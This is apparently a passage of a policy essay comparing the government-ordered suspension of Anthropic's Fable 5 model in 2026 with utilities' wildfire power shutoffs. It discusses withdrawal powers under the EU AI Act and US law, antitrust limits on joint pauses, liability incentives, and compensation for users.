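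The fear of favouritism had some basis. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The White House said the export controls had nothing to do with that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to them by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government also did not restrict OpenAI's models, although they could find the same flaws. An administration official said that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, which is consistent with acting on Anthropic's models alone. But without published criteria, the government could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

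Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would make that decision. California requires a utility to answer roughly the same questions after every shutoff.

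Critics abroad were more worried about depending on American companies. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Donald Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies able to check whether the safeguards held, while it was testing the models.

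When the dispute ended, Lutnick reserved the right, in his letter of 30 June, to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter gave no criteria for bringing them back and no right to a hearing or an appeal, and that the terms of the commitments remained secret. The firm had represented Legion and was not neutral, but these omissions matter to any business deciding whether to depend on the models.

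### Powers to withdraw a model

Few laws let an authority order a general-purpose AI model off the market.

| Measure | Can an authority order a model withdrawn? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, the European Commission can | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can seek fines | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but the state can seek fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
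| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No, it relies on voluntary cooperation | Signed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes, if a court agrees | Not law |

The EU has the most complete procedure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can evaluate a model if it suspects a serious risk across the Union. It may then hold talks with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. If that isn't enough, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

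This procedure would have given Anthropic the evidence and the hearing it lacked in June. Its weakness is that it is slow. An evaluation and talks could easily take longer than the whole Fable suspension did. But a regulator with a clear statute can sometimes act quickly and explain itself soon afterwards. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT at once in 2023 and twelve days later published its conditions for the service's return.

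California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the AI bills he signed in 2026 did not revive this "kill switch" requirement. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later dropped that rule in amendments agreed with the governor.

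Requiring a developer to build an off switch does not establish who may order its use. Anthropic could already switch Fable 5 off in June, so SB 1047's requirement would not have settled who was entitled to order Anthropic to do it.

Ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed an executive order that took the opposite approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by saying the government will refuse to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release, giving it up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft had allowed up to 90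 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14.

The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but within two weeks Anthropic needed a licence. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A framework is not entirely voluntary if companies that stay out risk losing their products overnight. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

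### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. They also had reason for concern because companies evaluating models would need no licence and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise that wording.

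After the Fable suspension in June, it is easy to see why Anthropic would want a judge involved. The government would have to produce evidence, and an official who disliked the company could not act alone. Going to court could also be quick, since in urgent cases a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, even before hearing the other side. Such an order generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, so the government would have had to justify the suspension before the end of June.

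Requiring that harm be "imminent" is a bigger obstacle to suspending a service than requiring a judge's approval. In the invented jailbreak example, suspending the only model that could help an attacker was clearly worthwhile, although the chance of an attack was 1%. A judge could reasonably find that an attack with a 1% chance of happening is not imminent. The government might also know that a model can help someone make a biological weapon without knowing of anyone about to try. Under a strict reading of "imminent", the government would have to leave that model on.

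In June, Anthropic proposed a power to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", a broader test. A bill could keep the judge and use that test, but require the government to provide stronger evidence to extend the order. The lack of licences for evaluators would then matter more, because a judge with no technical training would rely heavily on what evaluators said.

### Pausing together

Companies could also agree to stop together, so that attackers could not switch to a rival's model. In the invented example, when other models could give the same help, suspending one model cost $5 million more than it saved. Suppose instead that there is only one such rival, with as many users, and both companies stop. The chance of an attack falls to 0.1%, which avoids $90 million in expected harm. The two groups of users lose $60 million because they have no substitute, and displaced risk costs another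 $10 million, so the joint suspension has a net benefit of $20 million.

A joint suspension stops being worthwhile if a third company of the same size has to join, because users then lose $90 million and have even fewer alternatives. It therefore makes most sense when very few companies have the dangerous ability.

Competitors that agree to suspend their AI services risk violating US antitrust law, because they are restricting supply. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

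In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, and US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious about calls to competitors during an emergency.

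Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). An exemption could shelter companies that used safety as an excuse to delay a cheaper rival or keep prices up. Guidance can be narrower, as in 2014, when the federal antitrust agencies said companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyber threats.

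Guidance, though, covers only when the government will sue. It does not stop anyone else from suing, including customers, who brought the September suit and can claim three times their losses. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to warn each other about a jailbreak, but agreeing to switch off their models together would remain risky without an exemption or a government order.

Companies may be able to get much of the benefit of a coordinated suspension without agreeing to one. If each company independently publishes the conditions under which it would suspend a model, and a jailbreak that works on several models meets all of those conditions, the companies may stop within hours of each other. Antitrust law does not forbid companies from reacting separately to the same event. But they would have to choose their thresholds separately, since a joint promise to suspend at a particular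 severity score could count as an agreement.

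## Who answers for a wrong decision

An operator that decides on its own whether to suspend a service does not risk an antitrust suit, but it can still be sued for stopping the service needlessly and harming users, or for leaving it on and failing to prevent a disaster. If the law makes the operator liable for only one of these mistakes, it has a reason to risk the other.

The earlier rule for weighing the harms can show how strong this effect is. An operator should stop when the expected loss it avoids, (p − q) × L, is greater than the harm of stopping, C + D. An operator that looks only at its own bills will stop when

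f × (p − q) × L > s × (C + D)

An operator can have the right incentive to stop a service without paying for everything, as long as it pays about the same share of a disaster's cost as of the cost of stopping. Suppose a power shutoff avoids $2 million of expected fire damage but costs customers $20 million. A utility that pays for all the fire damage and 5% of its customers' losses compares $2 million with $1 million, so it cuts the power. If it paid 10% of each, it would compare $200,000 with $2 million and leave the power on, which is the right decision.

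### What the utilities paid for their shutoffs

The CPUC penalised PG&E $106 million over the autumn 2019 shutoffs, or about $55 for each account the company cut off. Most of the penalty was for failing to notify customers properly. The CPUC subtracted $86 million that PG&E's shareholders had already given customers in bill credits, which Governor Gavin Newsom had demanded at $100 per household and $250 per small business. Of the remaining $20 million, $12.2 million went to customers in the affected areas, $6.4 million to medical baseline customers there, and $1.4 million to a programme that helps people get backup batteries.

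Subtracting the credits was sensible, because a company that gains nothing by compensating people early will wait until someone orders it to. The amounts were less sensible. Michael Wara estimated that $100 roughly covered an average household's loss in the 9 October shutoff. But small businesses lost far more, and $250 would not have replaced a day's sales for many of them.

The penalty was for carrying out the shutoffs badly. In a separate decision in June 2021, CPUC chose a milder remedy for the utilities' failure to weigh the harm beforehand. It ordered all three companies to give up the revenue from electricity they would have sold during future shutoffs, until they could show that they had improved. Without that order, customers could have ended up paying for electricity they never received, because California sets in advance how much revenue a utility may collect and usually lets it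 recover any shortfall through later bills.

The sums are small, however. Catherine Wolfram estimated that losing power cost customers $1 billion, but at about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity they lost would have sold for $20 million. The regulator was reluctant to fine utilities because it wanted them to carry out shutoffs safely without becoming afraid to cut the power at all.

In 2022 the regulator announced further fines over the 2020 shutoffs, of $12 million for PG&E, $10 million for Southern California Edison and $24,000 for San Diego Gas & Electric. CBS News' *PG&E Among California Utilities Fined $22M Over 2020 Power Shutoffs* reported that the companies had 30 days to pay or ask for a hearing. The fines totaled about $23 for each account cut off that year. Like the earlier fines, these were for breaking notice and safety rules, not for cutting the power when no fire would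 have started.

### Gantner v. PG&E

Anthony Gantner, a Californian who lost power in PG&E's 2019 shutoffs, tried to make the company pay customers directly. He sought $2.5 billion on behalf of everyone affected, for spoiled food, lost business, dead phones and homes without running water. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its network for decades, not that they were unnecessary.

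A bankruptcy court dismissed the case and a district court agreed. The federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of California whether section 1759 of the state's Public Utilities Code barred such a claim. That section stops most courts from interfering with the CPUC's work. It blocks a lawsuit if the commission has authority over the subject, the commission has used that authority, and the suit would hinder its work. Both sides accepted that the commission had authority over shutoffs and had used it, so the case depended on whether a damages award would hinder the commission's work.

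The court decided unanimously in November 2023 that the lawsuit would interfere with the commission's oversight of shutoffs. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, gave two main reasons. First, the commission wants utilities to decide on a shutoff by comparing the danger of fire with the danger of an outage. A utility facing billions of dollars in customer claims might leave the power on to protect itself. Second, the commission already reviews each shutoff based on the conditions when the utility made its decision. A jury would have had to run a parallel review going back decades.

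Gantner objected that this gave utilities "a free pass for their own negligence". The court answered that customers could complain to the commission, but accepted that the commission cannot award them damages. Anyone left without compensation would have to ask the legislature to change the law. Loretta Lynch, a former president of the commission, had joined a former CPUC judge and a law professor in a brief supporting Gantner. They argued that the regulator should not be able to shield a utility from liability just by authorising one step in the chain of events that caused the harm (Lynch, 2022).

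The court's second reason is more convincing than its first. In the first, the court overlooks that liability already affects shutoff decisions, because utilities pay for the fires they start. Barring claims over outages while allowing claims over fires leaves the company with f close to 1 and s close to 0. The court may still have read the statute correctly, in which case the legislature created the imbalance.

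In *Anthony Gantner v. PG&E Corporation*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied this answer and upheld the dismissal. It is still unclear whether a customer can sue if a utility broke the commission's rules when it cut the power. The state court also did not decide whether PG&E's terms of service protect it. The company had argued that under those terms it is not liable for a shutoff if, in its "sole opinion", public safety requires one.

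Gantner's complaint also applies to AI. A provider that releases a model with weak safeguards and then has to withdraw it may be right to do so and still be to blame for the disruption.

### Lawsuits over power left on

Utilities have paid far more for fires than for shutoffs.

| Company | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Shutoffs in autumn 2019 | $106 million, including earlier bill credits |
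| California's three large utilities | Shutoffs in 2020 | $22 million in announced fines |
| PG&E | Fires up to 2018 | About $25.5 billion in settlements |
| PacifiCorp | Fires since 2020 | About $2.9 billion in settlements |
| Hawaiian Electric | Lahaina and other Maui fires, 2023 | About $2 billion as its share of a settlement |
| Xcel Energy | Marshall Fire, 2021 | About $640 million in a settlement |

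These amounts don't measure the legal cost of failing to cut the power, because many of the claims were also about rotten poles, untrimmed trees and old equipment. Fires also destroy homes and kill people, so they should cost a company more than a typical shutoff. The imbalance is in the share of the harm that the company pays for. PG&E's penalty for all its shutoffs that autumn was about 4% of Wara's upper estimate of the harm from just one of them, $2.5 billion.

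PacifiCorp's case is the clearest test of whether leaving the power on can be negligent. Strong winds drove fires across Oregon over the Labour Day weekend of 2020, and the company's managers kept its lines live despite warnings of extreme fire danger, according to OPB's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026). Victims of four fires sued as a group, arguing that PacifiCorp had done too little to insulate its wires and trim trees, and had no plan for shutting off the power in time. In 2023 a jury found the company grossly negligent. In later trials, 201 people won a total of $1.25 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility's Wildfire Lawsuits Head to Oregon Supreme Court* (2026).

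In April 2026 an appeals court threw out the verdict and the awards because of one sentence in the jury instructions, in which the judge told jurors they could assume that the evidence applied to every member of the group. The court did not decide that PacifiCorp had been right to leave the power on. PacifiCorp argues that the instruction was unfair because the fires were more than 100 miles apart and differed in important ways. The victims' lawyers reply that the judge never told jurors to treat proof about one fire as proof about all four. At the hearing on 3 November, many of the Oregon Supreme Court's judges seemed to doubt that the sentence had confused anyone, and noted that the jury had filled in a separate verdict form for each fire.

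On 20 November the Oregon Supreme Court widened its review of the PacifiCorp wildfire case to every issue raised in the appeal, including whether the victims should have been allowed to sue together. Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026) reported that no more damages trials will take place in the meantime. Both sides have until 11 January 2027 to submit further arguments, and the court will hear them on 6 April, according to Focal News' *Oregon Supreme Court Widens Review of PacifiCorp Wildfire Class Action* (2026).

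Estimates of what PacifiCorp might still owe range from $2.2 billion for about 2,000 people, in *Dispute over $2.2 billion to thousands of wildfire survivors* (Ehrlich, 2026), to tens of billions, in Claims Journal's reports. Awards so far average $6.2 million. At that rate, the group's roughly 2,400 members would receive about $15 billion in total, so the $2.2 billion estimate looks too low unless later awards are considerably smaller.

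The utilities Hawaiian Electric and Xcel settled before a trial could decide whether they should have cut the power. Maui County had accused Hawaiian Electric of leaving its lines on despite a red flag warning, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay its share of a $4 billion settlement. In Colorado, the Marshall Fire destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder. Investigators linked one of its two starting points to an Xcel line that had come loose in high wind. Xcel disputed this and settled in September 2025 without admitting fault. These settlements show that leaving the power on can be very expensive, but they set no standard for when a utility must cut it.

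Southern California Edison faces the largest case still to come. About 38,000 people have joined some 2,000 lawsuits over the Eaton fire, according to a company filing cited in DiGangi's *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’* (2026). A first trial in late January 2027 will consider whether Edison must pay for property damage even if it did nothing wrong. Edison argues that the tower where the fire began had been idle since 1971 and no longer counted as public infrastructure, which the no-fault rule requires. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reported that Judge Laura Seigle was sceptical and noted that the company cited no legal authority for this. If Edison wins this argument, the victims would have to prove negligence, for example in keeping the old line or in leaving the power on in the lines beside it.

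Edison also offers to pay victims who don't want to wait for the courts. By July 2026 it had offered more than $750 million this way, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). But only a fraction of survivors have taken part, Dixon reported in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (2026).

### Did liability make utilities too quick to cut the power?

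California's no-fault rule, known as inverse condemnation, treats a utility somewhat like a government that takes private land for a road. The utility serves the public, so the public should share the cost of the damage rather than leave it all to one homeowner. Courts have applied the rule to investor-owned utilities since 1999. In Oregon, the jury had to find PacifiCorp at fault before holding it liable. A utility that could prove it had followed a reasonable shutoff threshold would have a good defence in Oregon but would still have to pay for the houses in California.

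Coby Joseph's case study found that this liability influenced utilities more than penalties did. The amounts make that plausible. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing up to $30 billion in fire claims. When it later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, the court fined it $3.5 million.

The 2019 power shutoffs fit Joseph's finding. The regulator had told utilities to weigh the harm of a shutoff but had never penalized them for failing to, and they largely ignored the instruction. They responded instead to the threat of fire claims, cutting off power to more than two million accounts in eight weeks.

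It is harder to show that the utilities cut the power too readily. All three faced the same no-fault rule, but PG&E accounted for nine-tenths of the accounts cut off, so liability can't be the whole explanation. The rule was also 20 years old by then, whereas PG&E's lines had burned down a town just the year before, which would have alarmed even a company with no lawsuits to fear. Judging by the damage crews found afterwards, the largest shutoff probably prevented at least one fire.

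The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that liability gave PG&E little reason to keep its shutoffs small, because it paid almost nothing for each extra customer it cut off. San Diego Gas & Electric had faced fire lawsuits since 2007 and had spent years on switches and weather stations that helped keep its shutoffs small. Fire liability can therefore also reduce shutoffs if a utility responds by improving its network, though that takes years and a line can be switched off in minutes.

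Outside California, the lawsuits are pushing utilities in the same direction. Matthew Moore, a consultant who advises power companies, wrote in Power Magazine that utilities can no longer treat shutoffs as "optional or a last resort". He argued that they must be ready to answer whether they acted early enough. This is good advice for a utility with no shutoff plan, such as Hawaiian Electric in 2023. But as a general rule, it conflicts with California's requirement that a shutoff be a last resort, and it leaves out the harm to a patient whose oxygen machine stops.

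### What Anthropic's customers could claim

AI providers usually limit by contract what customers can recover when a service stops. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms have capped liability at one year's fees and excluded lost profits. So if a company spends $50,000 a year on a model and loses $400,000 of sales during a suspension, it could recover at most $50,000, and probably much less because the lost sales would not count.

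Some business customers also have a service-level agreement, which promises a minimum uptime and credits if the service falls short. Amazon's agreement for Bedrock, through which its cloud customers can use Claude and other models, has offered credits of 10% of the monthly charge for uptime below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 of June's 30 days, which put its uptime far below the threshold for the full credit. But the agreement has excluded events outside Amazon's reasonable control, and a government order is an obvious example.

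These exclusions give a provider a financial reason to wait for an order before withdrawing a model, because a voluntary suspension is harder to present as an event outside its control. Nothing suggests that this influenced Anthropic in June. A contract could remove the incentive by treating a documented safety suspension the same way as a compulsory one.

After Fable 5 returned, ordinary subscriptions covered it for less than two weeks. Subscribers then had to buy "usage credits" to keep using it. In its post about the return, Anthropic thanked users for their patience but did not mention a refund. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription had paid about $13 for the 19 days of the suspension but could still use Anthropic's other models, so a fair refund would have been a few dollars. A business that had to rebuild a product in a hurry could have lost much more.

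European consumers may have had a stronger claim than Americans. Under EU law, someone who pays for a digital service can demand a lower price for any period in which it did not match the contract, and the provider can't exclude this right in its terms. The claim would depend on whether the subscription was for Fable 5 specifically or just for access to Claude.

In the best-known lawsuit by a customer, Legion LegalTech sued the US government, not Anthropic, and would have had difficulty getting money from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but lost the deal when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the war. The US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the company nothing because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A business that lost access to Fable 5 was in a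 similar position.

No one had to compensate most users for their losses from the suspension. Anthropic lost revenue, but the government lost nothing directly, so officials had little financial reason to keep the suspension short.

### Harm from a model left running

The law is less settled when a provider leaves a dangerous model running. The clearest cases involve harm to the provider's own users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The company agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it should have restricted the service sooner.

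Victims of an attack carried out with a model's help would have a harder case, because they would need to show that the attacker used that model, that it made a real difference, and that the provider should have foreseen the crime. If the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, the provider could argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

An AI provider's position becomes much worse once somebody has warned it of a danger. PacifiCorp's opponents relied on the fact that its managers knew of the danger and still left the power lines on. Similarly, an AI provider that received a credible report of a severe jailbreak and kept the model running would find it difficult to call a later attack unforeseeable. This encourages providers to take reports seriously, but it can also discourage them from looking for flaws or writing down what they find.

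The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A person who suffers injury or property damage will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If a defect contributed to the harm, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. But businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses, so it would not help a company whose network an attacker had shut down.

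For now, many providers could expect to pay only a small share of the damage. In the invented example of a jailbreak in a model that no other could replace, a 30-day suspension avoided $90 million of expected harm and caused $40 million. If the provider expected to pay for a tenth of any damage from an attack, suspending the model would save it $9 million in expected damages but lose it $15 million in revenue. It would therefore leave the model on, though suspending it would leave society $50 million better off. A company that could not afford to pay for a $10 billion attack would have even less financial reason to prevent one.

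### Credits, immunity, reports and review

Automatic credits are the simplest way to compensate users. A flat payment like Newsom's is quick and requires no proof of loss. But it overpays people who were barely affected and badly underpays the few who suffered serious harm, so it works best alongside a claims process for users who depend on the service.

For AI, credits could also make the wrong decision more likely. If the provider in the invented example also had to repay users' $30 million of losses, it would compare $9 million for an attack with $45 million for suspending the model, and would have even more reason to leave it on. Full credits make sense only if the provider would also pay most of the cost of an attack. If it had to pay the full cost, it would compare $90 million with $45 million and suspend the model. Until the law requires something closer to that, it would be better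 to pay users from an insurance fund that all large providers contribute to. California has a fund of this kind for fires, which utilities can draw on when claims exceed $1 billion.

Immunity for suspensions made in good faith could instead reduce the legal risk of stopping. Immunity suits AI providers better than electric utilities, because utilities already have strong reasons to cut the power, while AI providers have strong reasons to keep a model running. But it should be narrow: a provider should have to show what evidence it had, and immunity should not cover earlier carelessness that made the suspension necessary. PG&E's "sole opinion" clause shows how far a company might otherwise stretch it, since almost any decision is safe from challenge if only the company's opinion counts. Immunity would also do little about lost revenue, which is probably the main reason not to suspend.

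Public reports cost much less and help with both needless suspensions and failures to suspend, provided that a company also has to report when it considered a suspension and decided against it. After 2019, the California Public Utilities Commission introduced a standard template for the reports that utilities file after each power shutoff, which makes them easier to compare, and required annual reports on the utilities' progress. Such reports can reveal that a company never considered the harm to its users, as they did with utilities in California. But they don't compensate anyone, and a company that expects opponents to quote its report in court will have its lawyers write a guarded one.

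American aviation law offers a way around that problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, but nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence. An independent board for AI suspensions could work on the same terms. It could have the power to demand records from both the provider and the government, and it could put details that would help attackers in a confidential annex.

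Such a board would need a deadline, since California's regulator took more than 18 months to rule on the 2019 shutoffs. It would also have to guard against hindsight bias. The jurors in Oregon knew that the fires had happened when they judged the decision to leave the power on, and hindsight can just as unfairly make a suspension look foolish when no harm follows. The board could reduce this bias by reviewing some decisions within days, before anyone can tell how they turned out, and using only what the operator knew at the time.
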